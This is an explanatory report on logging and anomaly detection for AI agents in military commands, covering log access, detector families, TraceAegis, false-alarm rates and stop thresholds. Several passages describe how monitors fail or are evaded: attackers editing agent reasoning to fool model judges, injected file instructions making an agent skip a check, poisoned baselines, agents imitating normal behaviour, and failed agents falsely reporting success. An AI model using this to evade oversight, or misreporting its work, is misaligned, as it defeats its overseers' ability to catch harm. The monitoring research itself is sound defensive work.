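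Samuel (2026), in *Transforming in Contact*, proposes settling such questions in advance. Inspectors general and the relevant congressional committees would have predefined rights to the logs, and reviews would follow at fixed points, for example after 30, 90 and 180 days. Contracts would require vendors to preserve evidence and show it to investigators, with some protection for trade secrets. Samuel is a physician with legal training, and the proposal has no official force. It would help Congress, because a committee cannot easily request a log it does not know exists. The last review, at 180 days, would come just as six months of searchable storage ran out.

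American criminal courts have a procedure for classified evidence that lets a judge approve a summary in place of the original. A summary of D-417 would have to include the time 19:40 from a database reply, because the case depends on it, but an official trying to protect the database might well leave it out.

Allies need matching retention periods as well as access to each other's logs. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, notes in its security manual that retention periods are important for ensuring enough log history. If one partner keeps its logs of a hand-off for five years and the other for one, the joint record lasts only a year. Over-classification can leave an ally with an incomplete record from the start, by hiding the entry that explains losses among its own soldiers.

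Victims are the least likely to see any of the records, and few of them would want the raw trace. They could use a plain account of what the staff knew and when, and a statement from an outsider with security clearance who has compared that account with the log. The hashes would let the outsider confirm that the military had not altered the entries.

### What developers can see

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. The companies are OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, complained in a July 6 letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had released virtually no details of the contracts, except that they allow "lawful operational use". The public therefore does not know whether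 a developer can see the prompts and outputs, only usage totals, or nothing.

Warren asked for the full contracts and any differences between them, including whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of target selection, how it validates AI-generated targeting information, and what safeguards apply to mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. She did not ask about logs or what the developers can see, though the contracts might reveal the latter. An answer about validation would probably describe the procedure, but only logs could show whether staff followed it in a particular case.

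A developer's need for access depends partly on its terms of use. The Pentagon is in litigation with Anthropic over contractual limits on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. A developer that sets such limits needs some record of use to check that customers respect them. A developer that permits any lawful use has less to check, but it still needs examples of failures to fix its model. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. If a model failed in the same way at several commands on a classified network, its developer might never learn of it, and each command might think its own case was isolated.

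Giving the developer full access to the records would expose military plans to a company that may employ foreign staff and sell to other governments. The company would also be reading evidence about its own product. It would be safer for the developer's cleared employees to read selected entries on government premises. For D-417, engineers could instead recreate the failure with invented unit names and send it to the developer as an unclassified test.

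### The case for openness and the case for secrecy

The first argument for wider access is that commands would otherwise investigate themselves. The command that made a mistake usually holds the records of it, and by June the Pentagon still had not published its Minab report. Wider access would also reveal patterns, since an inspector who could read the logs of ten headquarters might find that a stale database entry, which looks like bad luck in a single case, is a fault in all of them.

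There are also serious reasons for secrecy. An enemy who knew that the agent in D-417 relies on old status entries could plan an attack around that weakness. Officers who expect their written reasons to appear in a newspaper may write bland ones or use the telephone instead, making the log less useful to everyone. Each additional archive or reader also gives spies another target.

Both sides could accept long retention, because a log can stay locked for decades, and deleting it would keep it even from cleared investigators. They would still disagree about when to release it. Treating the contents separately helps, because they lose their military value at different rates. The attack time in D-417 is worthless to an enemy by the next evening, so the headquarters could release it fairly soon. The way the agent ranks units stays valuable for as long as any headquarters uses that agent, and only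 cleared investigators should see it during that time.

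## How does anomaly detection flag unusual agent behaviour?

Even a cleared investigator can read only a few of the runs in a log, so software has to check the rest. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis, describes a design that most of these programs share. The software divides the log into sessions, for example one per agent run. It converts each session into a form it can compare with others, computes a score, and raises an alarm if the score passes a limit.

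### Building a baseline

Suppose that a regional command has a supply agent that reads stock records, checks the status of units and drafts a report on shortages. To build a baseline, engineers collect a few thousand of its past traces, remove the runs they know went wrong, and summarise the rest:

| What the software compares | Normal for the supply agent | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools used** | Stock records, unit status, report editor | A query to a targeting database |
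| **Order** | Reads the records, then writes | Sends the report before reading anything |
| **Data volume** | 20 to 60 MB per run | 900 MB |
| **Timing** | Starts at 05:00, takes four minutes | Starts at 02:00, takes three hours |
| **Destinations** | The logistics staff's inbox | An address outside the command |
| **Permissions requested** | Read only | Permission to change a unit's status |
| **Contacts between agents** | One transport agent | Messages to 30 agents |

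If an intruder was already using the agent during those weeks and nobody noticed, the baseline will treat the intrusion as normal.

The limits also have to allow for variation in the agent's own behaviour. Richard and colleagues suggest measuring this by running the agent repeatedly on one task, with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. Yagubyan's office agents varied less in which tools they called than in the arguments they passed, so limits on arguments usually need to be looser.

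Many agents, such as the little-used ones on GenAI.mil, have too short a history for these methods. Engineers could pool the runs of agents that do similar work, but then some harmless agents will look odd. A supply agent in the Pacific may query port records that its European counterparts never open because it has more ports to watch. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating computer intrusions, compares a suspicious item both with its closest match and with harmless items of the same type. It instructs the analysing model that behaviour must look suspicious in itself as well as different.

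### The main families of detectors

| Family | Input | Output | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules** | One tool call, or a few | Allow, block or alert, with the name of the rule | Almost none, but people must write the rules |
| **Statistical limits** | Counts, sizes and times | Distance from normal | Very low |
| **Sequence models** | Tool calls in order, sometimes with their text | A score for the run or for each step | Low to moderate |
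| **Data graphs** | Tool calls and the data that passed between them | A score, sometimes with the suspicious link | Moderate, plus the work of recording the links |
| **Second AI model** | The trace as text | A verdict with a written explanation | Highest |

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the best recent overview, reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Only nine are mainly about detecting anomalies. Four of the nine detectors can raise an alarm while the agent is still running, and the other five need the finished record. Three of the nine can point to a particular agent or action, while the rest can flag only the run as a whole. A headquarters that wants to stop a bad order before it reaches a unit would therefore have few designs to choose from.

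### Fixed rules

A rule is a condition that software can check, such as "the supply agent never opens the targeting database". Richard and colleagues describe designs in which a checker applies the rules when the model's output becomes a tool call, so it can block the call before it runs.

In D-417, a rule against moving any unit whose status was more than four hours old would have stopped B Company's move, because the company's status was over eight hours old, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand. Engineers also cannot turn every intention into a rule. For example, "Propose only moves that serve the commander's plan" is too vague for a checker to apply. Some rules also have to allow for chance. An engineer might require the agent to consult the attack timetable in at least 95% of unit moves. Ten omissions in a row would then be strong evidence of a problem, though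 a single omission would not.

Rules can also work without any past runs. One of the nine detectors, by Felix George and colleagues, looks for stuck agents. According to Wang and colleagues, it flags a run when the same calls keep recurring with little change in their content.

Signatures, which are fixed rules written by people, have historically worked better in cybersecurity than generic anomaly flags, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on expert interviews about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. The experts still favoured anomaly detection for new threats, since nobody can write a signature for a threat that hasn't been seen before.

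### Statistical limits

Suppose that the supply agent reads 40 MB per run on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 10 MB. A run that reads 95 MB is then

$$z = \frac{95 - 40}{10} = 5.5$$

standard deviations above normal, and a limit of 4 would flag it. If a few harmless runs are always very large, such as a monthly inventory, engineers would do better to base the limit on past extremes, for example the largest 0.1% of runs.

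Software can also compare the whole mix of tools. Richard and colleagues cite a framework called MI9 that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of proportions differ. If $P$ is the old mix, $Q$ the new one and $M$ their average, the divergence is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

Last month, 80% of the supply agent's calls went to stock records and 20% to unit status. This week, 60% went to stock records, 20% to unit status and 20% to personnel files. $D$ is then about 0.08, on a scale from 0 for identical mixes to 0.69 for mixes with nothing in common. If ordinary weeks differ by only 0.01, a value of 0.08 should trigger an alarm. MI9 also uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether the new ones tend to rank higher. A single extreme value has little effect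 on the result.

These calculations take little enough compute to run on every session. They detect bulk copying, runaway costs and activity at unusual hours, but they miss false content in a message of ordinary size.

Anomaly detectors can perform much better when they see the text of an agent's tool calls and the replies. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), a detector that had only tool names, reply lengths and a hash of each call's arguments scored 0.64 on AUROC, while the same type of detector scored 0.917 with the text of the arguments and replies. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked run above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attackers mostly substituted a file name or falsified a reply, without changing which tools the agent called. A headquarters could reduce the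 risk of leaks by giving its detector only the metadata, but on this evidence the detector would then be of little use.

Steady behaviour is also easy to imitate. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that many automated programs on networks run quietly and persistently by design, and that malicious programs can resemble them. One expert in *Signals in the Noise* thought a sufficiently advanced AI could make its activity indistinguishable from legitimate activity.

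### Action sequences

A sequence model uses the order of the agent's steps. In its simplest form, it relies on counts from past traces. Suppose the supply agent has read logistics data 1,000 times. It checked unit status next on 500 of those occasions and queried the targeting database on 10, so the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. The score of a run with $n$ steps is the average of minus the natural logarithm of each step's probability, given the step before:

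$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(a_i \mid a_{i-1})$$

Here $a_i$ is step number $i$, and the first step follows a "start" marker. The logarithm makes rare steps count heavily:

| Step | Usual run | Probability | $-\ln P$ | Odd run | Probability | $-\ln P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads logistics data | 0.6 | 0.51 | Reads logistics data | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 2 | Checks unit status | 0.5 | 0.69 | Queries targeting database | 0.01 | 4.61 |
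| 3 | Drafts report | 0.8 | 0.22 | Drafts report | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| **Average** | | | **0.48** | | | **1.78** |

The example assumes that the agent is equally likely to draft a report after either query. A threshold of 1.2 flags the odd run but not the usual one. Engineers would normally score harmless runs kept out of the baseline, then set the threshold above nearly all of those scores.

The average hides odd steps in long runs. If the ordinary steps average 0.48, a five-step run with one targeting query scores 1.31 and triggers the alarm, but a six-step run scores 1.17 and passes. In a run of 50 steps the score is only 0.56. The software should therefore also check the highest single-step score, or the average over a short stretch of steps.

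A step that has never occurred has a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common remedy is to add one to every count. With 20 possible tools, a step that never followed the 1,000 readings of logistics data gets a probability of 1/1,020, which adds 6.93 to the sum.

This model considers only the step immediately before, so it misses combinations of steps that are unusual only over a longer sequence. *LumiMAS* (2025), one of the detectors in the survey, instead uses an LSTM autoencoder. An LSTM is a neural network that carries information forward from earlier steps, and an autoencoder learns to compress normal examples and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a new run badly, the run probably differs from those in its training data. Its inputs are measures of the agents' behaviour and text from their outputs, and the network is fairly small to keep delays short.

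A detector that checks only the sequence of tool names will miss errors in the content of the calls. If somebody falsifies the stock records, the supply agent will still read them, check unit status and draft its report in the usual order.

### Data graphs

A sequence of tool calls can show that an agent sent a message after querying a targeting database, while a graph can show that the message contained coordinates from that database. Each tool call is a point in the graph, and a link joins two calls if data from one went into the other.

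Zavrak's software infers these links by matching text. It joins two calls if the later call's arguments contain the first 50 characters of the earlier call's reply, or any of the reply's first five words that is longer than four characters. This would catch an agent that copies the start of a file into an email, but would miss a paraphrase. The software also skips replies of more than 1,000 characters, which would probably include any list of a few dozen units. Surapani and colleagues recommend an audit log that records "was derived from" links while the agent runs, which would reduce the need to infer them afterwards.

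In Zavrak's tests, the links added little. The best graph network scored 0.917, a simple network without links scored 0.896, and a set of decision trees without links scored 0.975 on the same text. Better links might have helped more, but on this evidence a headquarters should give its detector the text before building a graph.

MindGuard, which Zavrak compares with this approach, builds its graph from the model's attention weights, the internal values that determine how much each part of the text contributes to the next word. Its developers report an average precision of 94% to 99% in detecting tools that carry hidden malicious instructions. But customers need access to the model's internals to use it, which vendors of closed models may not allow.

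### A second model

A second AI model can read the trace as text and judge whether the agent's actions suit its task. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a model to check a run at intervals, and the agent is halted before its next step if the model finds an anomaly. These anomalies include invented tool parameters, endless loops, and steps that are plausible individually but wasteful overall. In D-417, such a model could detect that B Company's status was eight hours old, which counting tool calls would not reveal.

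The cost rises quickly with the number of checks. At the text sizes used in the storage estimate, a model needs roughly 250,000 tokens to read a run of 50 actions once, but more than six million if it rereads the run from the beginning after every action. Some detectors save money by passing only selected extracts to the judging model. Wang and colleagues warn that if the selection drops the decisive passage, later analysis cannot recover it.

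Model judges are also unreliable. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no judge did well on every type of task, and a study in which rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the judges' verdicts. When researchers edited an agent's reasoning but not its actions, one type of judging error rose by up to 90%. An attacker who can influence the agent's reasoning could therefore mislead the judge. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to sorting cases for human attention than to certifying that a system is safe.

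### How TraceAegis works

TraceAegis, a detector described by Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), combines several of these methods. It works out a hierarchy of tools from past runs, derives rules for each branch, and checks new runs against both the hierarchy and the rules. It uses data from a gateway between the agent and its tools, which records the inputs, outputs and order of the calls. It does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a vendor might refuse to disclose.

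Their main example is a clinic agent that directs patients to the right department. The agent calls one tool for a list of symptom keywords and another to recommend departments. It then calls one or more of 18 department tools, each of which returns a checklist for the visit. TraceAegis builds its baseline in four stages:

1. It gives each tool a provisional level, based on the tool's earliest position in any past run. Suppose the agent calls orthopaedics third and psychiatry fourth in one run, and the reverse in another. Both departments have come third at the earliest, so both start at level 3.
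2. It adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the runs. Tools on the same level can swap places without causing an alarm.
3. It splits each run into units with one tool from each level. A visit to both departments becomes "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry".
4. A language model compares many examples of each unit and writes a rule, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

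TraceAegis splits a new run into units in the same way. If the sequence of steps in a unit has never occurred before, it flags the run. If the sequence is familiar, a language model compares the details with the rule and should flag, for example, a patient with foot pain being sent to the ear, nose and throat department. Zavrak's overview lists TraceAegis as needing no language model at this stage, but Liu and colleagues publish the prompt for that model.

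The comparison is quite lenient because two lists of conditions match if at least one pair of items agrees, and extra items do not count against the run. A supply agent that ordered fuel for both a real convoy and an invented one might therefore pass.

For their tests, Liu and colleagues simulated the clinic agent and a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had a new order of steps, and the other half had a familiar order with the wrong content, such as back pain leading to psychiatry. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies found (1 is perfect):

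| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis improved detection most when the agent's steps came in a normal order but their content was wrong. In the purchasing test, GPT-OSS-120B found only 13 of the 150 such runs alone and 130 with TraceAegis. All five models tested are at least a year old, so a current model might do better unaided.

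The hierarchy contributed most of the benefit. When the researchers removed it from the clinic test, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.948 to 0.499, far below its score with no help. The rules had become muddled, and one, for example, mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. The company's testers hid instructions in a file the agent would read, which made it write its report before doing a check that should have come first. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 planted anomalies of this general type, or 94.3%. That figure does not measure how many harmless runs it flagged.

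TraceAegis suits agents with a fixed routine. It rejects a run that returns to a higher level of the tool hierarchy, but an intelligence agent may have good reason to search again after reading a report. New runs can also add relationships between tools to the baseline but cannot cancel old ones, so if a bad run gets into the training data, engineers would have to remove it and rebuild the hierarchy.

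### Results on civilian data

All of the published results in this table come from civilian data:

| Detector | Test data | Anomalies found | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | Simulated clinic | 97% | About 8% |
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | Simulated purchasing | 93% | About 6% |
| Zavrak, decision trees | RAS-Eval: calendar, alarm, file, database and web tasks | 93% | 7% |
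| Zavrak, decision trees | ATBench: short runs with 2,084 different tools | 64% | 27% |
| Pathak and colleagues, decision trees | Traces of multi-agent systems | Up to 98% | Not stated by Zavrak |
| Temporal Attack Patterns | 35,000 synthetic traces | Not stated by Zavrak | 67% |

The false positive rates for TraceAegis are estimates from its reported precision and accuracy, which imply about 300 harmless test runs per agent. Wang and colleagues' nine detectors include one by Divya Pathak and colleagues, which uses 16 measurements from each trace to find "silent" failures, in which a run goes wrong without reporting an error.

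Zavrak's study best shows how reliable such figures are. RAS-Eval contains 80 tasks, and Zavrak kept the tasks used for training out of the test. When runs of the same task appeared in both the training and test data, the metadata-only detector's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90. The detector had apparently learned which tools belong to which task, which would not help it with an unfamiliar task. A defence ministry should ask any vendor how it split its data between training and testing.

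The attacks in RAS-Eval were also unusually easy to find. In 82% of them, the attacker changed both the agent's inputs to a tool and the tool's replies. When the attacker changed only the inputs, Zavrak's graph detector caught 21 of 57 runs. The military equivalent might be a single altered grid reference in an otherwise routine query. All of the attacked runs came from one AI model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the detector may partly have recognised that model's writing style. It also used only the first 512 characters of each input or reply, so it would have missed anything suspicious after that.

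Zavrak trained these detectors on labelled examples of attacks. With a tenth of the labels, they reached 85% to 96% of the AUROC they achieved with all of them, but a headquarters with a new type of agent may have no labelled attacks. Wang and colleagues list 18 public datasets of agent traces, mostly from programming, computer use and tool-calling tests, and describe none as military. Richard and colleagues note that many of the methods they discuss are still described only in preprints, and that nobody has validated them in command and control.

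### One run, slow drift and many agents

The supply agent's query to the targeting database is a point anomaly, meaning it stands out within a single run. Most of the detectors above look for point anomalies.

Slow drift is harder to find because no single run stands out. Suppose an agent consults the attack timetable before 90% of unit moves, and the figure falls by one percentage point a week. If the software compares each week with the one before and allows a change of up to five points, it will never raise an alarm, even though the figure has fallen to 60% after 30 weeks. If it compares each week with the original 90%, it will raise an alarm in the sixth week.

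Richard and colleagues cite work in which self-updating baselines detected sudden changes faster than fixed limits did. But they warn that such a baseline can adjust to a gradual decline and fail to flag it, so they recommend pairing it with a fixed reference. One way to provide that reference is to keep an unchanged copy of the agent as the command approved it, with its original memory, and regularly give both versions the same sample of current requests. If their answers diverge, the agent in service has changed. A fixed reference becomes outdated, however, when a war changes the agent's work.

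Some patterns are visible only across many agents. Suppose 300 supply agents each look up one fuel depot outside their own region. One such query is normal for any agent, but together they have produced a map of 300 depots. To detect this pattern, the software has to count queries by record type as well as by agent. In the real case of OpenAI's agents, no single transcript could have shown the size of the group.

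Wang and colleagues describe a detector called MAStitch that assesses each agent's part of a trace, then combines the results with the wider context. They also cite a study that found private information passing between agents even when it never appeared in the final output, so a detector that checks only final outputs would miss these leaks. Testing agents individually can also be misleading. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time alone.

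Comparing an agent with its peers doesn't reveal a change that affects them all. An update to a shared model could alter every supply agent on the same day, and each would still resemble the others. The software therefore also needs to compare the whole group's behaviour with its past behaviour.

A detector cannot find a pattern across agents if it receives only some of their logs. Such a pattern could span the Pentagon's unclassified, secret and top-secret networks. One-way links normally carry data towards the more secret network, so a common detector would naturally go on the top-secret one. Its operators would then need a way to warn staff on the less secret networks.

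## How far can the alarms be trusted, and who acts on them?

Staff have to decide whether to believe each warning from a detector. Most warnings will be false even if the detector is good, because harmless runs vastly outnumber harmful ones.

Suppose that an armed force's agents make a million runs a day and that ten of these are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful runs and has a false positive rate of 1%, which is lower than any of the civilian rates above. On an average day it raises 9.5 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is

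$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 9{,}999.9} \approx 0.00095$$

or slightly less than one in a thousand. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, more than 100 people would have to work eight-hour shifts to find nine or ten harmful runs. A smaller system has the same problem in proportion. With April's 180,000 sessions a week, GenAI.mil would get about 260 false alarms a day and one true alarm every four days.

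People often overlook how rare an event is when judging whether an alarm is real, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged about 1 in 100,000 of the others, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged only 70% of the 20, with the same false positive rate, the share would drop to 58%, so the share depends much more on false alarms than on missed intrusions. Axelsson had little data on real intrusions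 and had to assume how many occurred. No comparable figure for military agents appears to be public.

For half the alarms in the million-run example to be real, the detector could raise only 9.5 false alarms a day, which means a false positive rate of

$$r = \frac{9.5}{999{,}990} \approx 0.00095\%$$

Published detectors have false-alarm rates far above this. *AgentForesight* (2026) reports a rate of 2.37% for its own detector, which is about 2,500 times too high, and over 90% for two small open models. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, judged whether an agent had made a decision its user should hear about. They flagged between 12% and 88% of the samples that needed no alert, depending on the model, method and test.

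Some studies report a much higher share of real alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from mainstream safety monitors were false, so roughly half were real. But test sets usually contain far more bad runs than real traffic does, which raises the share of alarms that are real. In the main test set of *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), 596 of 660 runs had failed. A ministry told that half of a product's alarms are real should ask what share of the test runs were harmful.

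A headquarters should also ask whether the false positive rate applies to runs or to single actions. If a detector checks each of 50 actions and wrongly flags 1% of them independently, about 39% of harmless runs will trigger at least one alarm. In practice, alarms tend to cluster, so they affect fewer runs than this calculation predicts. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector for agent calls that leak information. At a nominal flag rate of 5% of calls, independent errors would have affected about 69% of episodes, but the actual figure was 59%. Only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, which is the more useful figure for a headquarters that plans to halt whole runs.

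### Combining and ranking alarms

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when several detectors agree. The effect depends on whether they make the same mistakes. In this table, each detector again catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| Condition for an alarm | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.095% |
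| Two detectors with independent errors | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Three detectors with independent errors | 8.6 | 1 | 90% |
| Two detectors, where the second repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms | 9.0 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

The last row is probably closest to reality, because a harmless but unusual run is likely to look odd by several measures at once. Naagarajan and Streif combined the model's internal activations, tool errors and the text of the run, and reached an AUROC of 0.813, compared with just under 0.79 for the activations alone. The researchers conclude that when failures are rare, a monitor like theirs should rank runs for human reviewers, not replace the reviewers.

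Staff can rank alarms by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. Suppose an alarm about a fuel report has a 1% chance of being real, and the harm would have a severity of 1. Another alarm, about a unit's move during an attack, has only a 0.1% chance of being real, but the harm would have a severity of 500. The expected harm is 0.01 for the fuel report and 0.5 for the move, so staff should check the move first. The severity estimate has to come from a source other than the agent's own data, which made the move look routine in D-417.

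Yan and colleagues found that real and false alarms often had similar scores, so no cut-off could separate them cleanly. Their software learns from runs that people have verified as safe, then puts the alarms that look most like false ones at the front of the queue. When reviewers had time for only 5% of the alarms, the software found a third more false alarms than the best older method tested. A headquarters would probably want to reverse the queue and start with the alarms least likely to be false. The software only reorders alarms, so a ranking mistake delays the review of a real alarm but does not delete the alarm.

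### When normal behaviour changes

These calculations assume that the false positive rate stays the same, which is unlikely in a war. The supply agent described earlier reads 40 MB per run on average, and the software flags any run above 80 MB. If an operation begins and the average doubles to 80 MB, the software will flag about half of the agent's harmless runs. If its unit moves to another region, the agent will also contact new agents and send reports to new addresses, both of which count as anomalies against its old baseline.

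A model update can have a similar effect. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer, and used successful runs to set its alarm threshold. When they gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false alarm rate tripled, although the new model completed some tasks that the old one had failed. They recommend recalibrating the threshold after each such change.

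A change to someone else's model can also weaken a detector. Naagarajan and Streif tested agents that served simulated customers. When they replaced the model that played the customer, the AUROC of their text-based detector fell from 0.805 to 0.547, barely better than chance. The detector that used the agent's internal activations held up. In a coalition, an ally's model update could therefore weaken a headquarters' detector even if the headquarters had changed nothing.

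An enemy can also feed the agent false reports. If they arrive while engineers are building the baseline, the agent's reaction to them is counted as normal behaviour. If they arrive later, they can cause so many harmless anomalies that staff stop checking the alarms. Axelsson notes that burglar alarms are easiest to defeat in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms, and thinks a security officer who receives mostly false alarms would quickly learn to ignore them all.

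A headquarters could prepare separate baselines for routine work, exercises and operations, and switch between them when an order goes out. But it would have little data for the first days of a war, and exercises are only a rough substitute. Engineers would also need to know which recent runs had succeeded before building a new baseline from them, and the result of a supply decision may not be clear for days. If they reset the baseline too hastily, they could also count an intruder's activity as normal.

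### A review of 240 testing practices

In August 2026, Richard and colleagues published a review of how armed forces test AI, including how they decide that a system in service has changed. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 practices. To count as a practice, a test activity had to be described in enough detail to identify what it examined, at which stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, chosen through personal contacts, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They then worked out what each testing method takes for granted about the system, and kept eight assumptions:

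| Assumption | How an agent can break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and test samples | It devises new actions while it runs |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses which sources to query |
| The system's connections stay as they were during testing | It gains tools and sub-agents after approval |
| Repeated trials sample a stable process | A small early difference changes the rest of the run |
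| Test results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes while its version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents exchange messages that no tester has seen |
| An operator has the understanding, authority and time to step in | It produces work faster than people can review it |

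The fifth assumption matters most for a baseline, which is a kind of test result. According to Richard and colleagues, current practice ties retesting to software releases and offers no method for setting a new baseline when an agent's behaviour has changed but its configuration has not. An agent's behaviour could therefore change considerably after the command approved it, and no one would be required to retest it.

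In one scenario, an agent reorders priorities across several levels of command. Even if a detector flags the change, staff may not know whether to accept it, because the output would look the same whether the agent had good new intelligence or had misunderstood the commander's intent. Engineers would have to replay the run to look for the cause.

The review warns that a baseline that updates itself can come to treat a slow decline as normal, and it suggests requiring approval for changes to an agent in service. One option is to let the agent's memory adapt while freezing the parts that carry out actions. Another, modelled on aviation and nuclear power, is to require fresh approval when behaviour changes by more than a set amount. A command could also approve a limited range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. In each case, it would make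 sense to run the old baseline alongside the new one for a while, so that staff can see which alarms have disappeared.

The review does not settle how large a change should lead to new tests, a return to the previous version or retirement. The researchers saw only public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. They inferred most of the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods, and did not test any agents themselves. They also left the eighth assumption largely unassessed because it requires experiments with people, so the review offers little evidence on whether an officer could act on an alarm in time.

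### Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

Even with a perfect baseline, a monitor would detect only unusual behaviour. In D-417, the agent searched a database, listed its options and recommended the fastest one, as it presumably did every night. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar civilian case in which an agent edited a document exactly as planned, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style. The monitor could not distinguish this run from a successful one.

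The monitor worked best when an agent struggled for a long time. It caught 61% of failures in tasks involving several applications, 22% in browser tasks, and none in document or media player tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly and confidently. The agents' own reports were little help, since 64 of the 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success. A headquarters should therefore check important conclusions against their sources even when no alarm has sounded.

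A good response to a surprise can look anomalous to a detector. Suppose an enemy destroys a bridge at 02:00, and the supply agent immediately contacts 30 transport agents, reads 900 MB of road data and works for three hours. Its behavior would match four anomalies in the earlier table, yet it might be doing what the commander needs. A detector that also received information about the bridge might lower the anomaly score, but someone has to provide that information during the emergency.

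The same measure can be related to failure in opposite ways for different jobs. In tests by Naagarajan and Streif, agents that failed at airline tasks tended to produce longer runs, while those that failed at retail tasks produced slightly shorter ones. A rule that flagged long runs would have helped detect failures in the airline tasks but not in the retail tasks.

An agent or intruder trying to avoid detection may stay close to normal behaviour. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that their monitor would catch such an agent, and they recommend never training an agent against its own monitor, because this would teach it to evade detection.

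The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of safety. In the million-run example, about 990,000 runs a day raise no alarm, and on average they include one harmful run every two days. That number is low mostly because harmful runs are rare. Even with the detector switched off, 99.999% of runs would be harmless.

### When to stop an agent

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but that a detector is useless if everyone ignores its signals.

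A simple rule follows from comparing the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a run will do harm, $C_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of stopping a harmless run, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of letting a harmful one continue. If staff stop the run, the expected cost of a mistake is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}$. If they let it continue, it is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Stopping is better when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}$$

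which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, stopping the agent is justified when the probability that an alarm is correct exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A single alarm from the example has only a 0.095% chance of being correct, so it would justify a stop only if a miss did more than 1,050 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Two alarms with independent errors would raise the probability to 8%, which is enough to justify a stop, but the pair that often made the same mistakes would raise it to only 0.3%.

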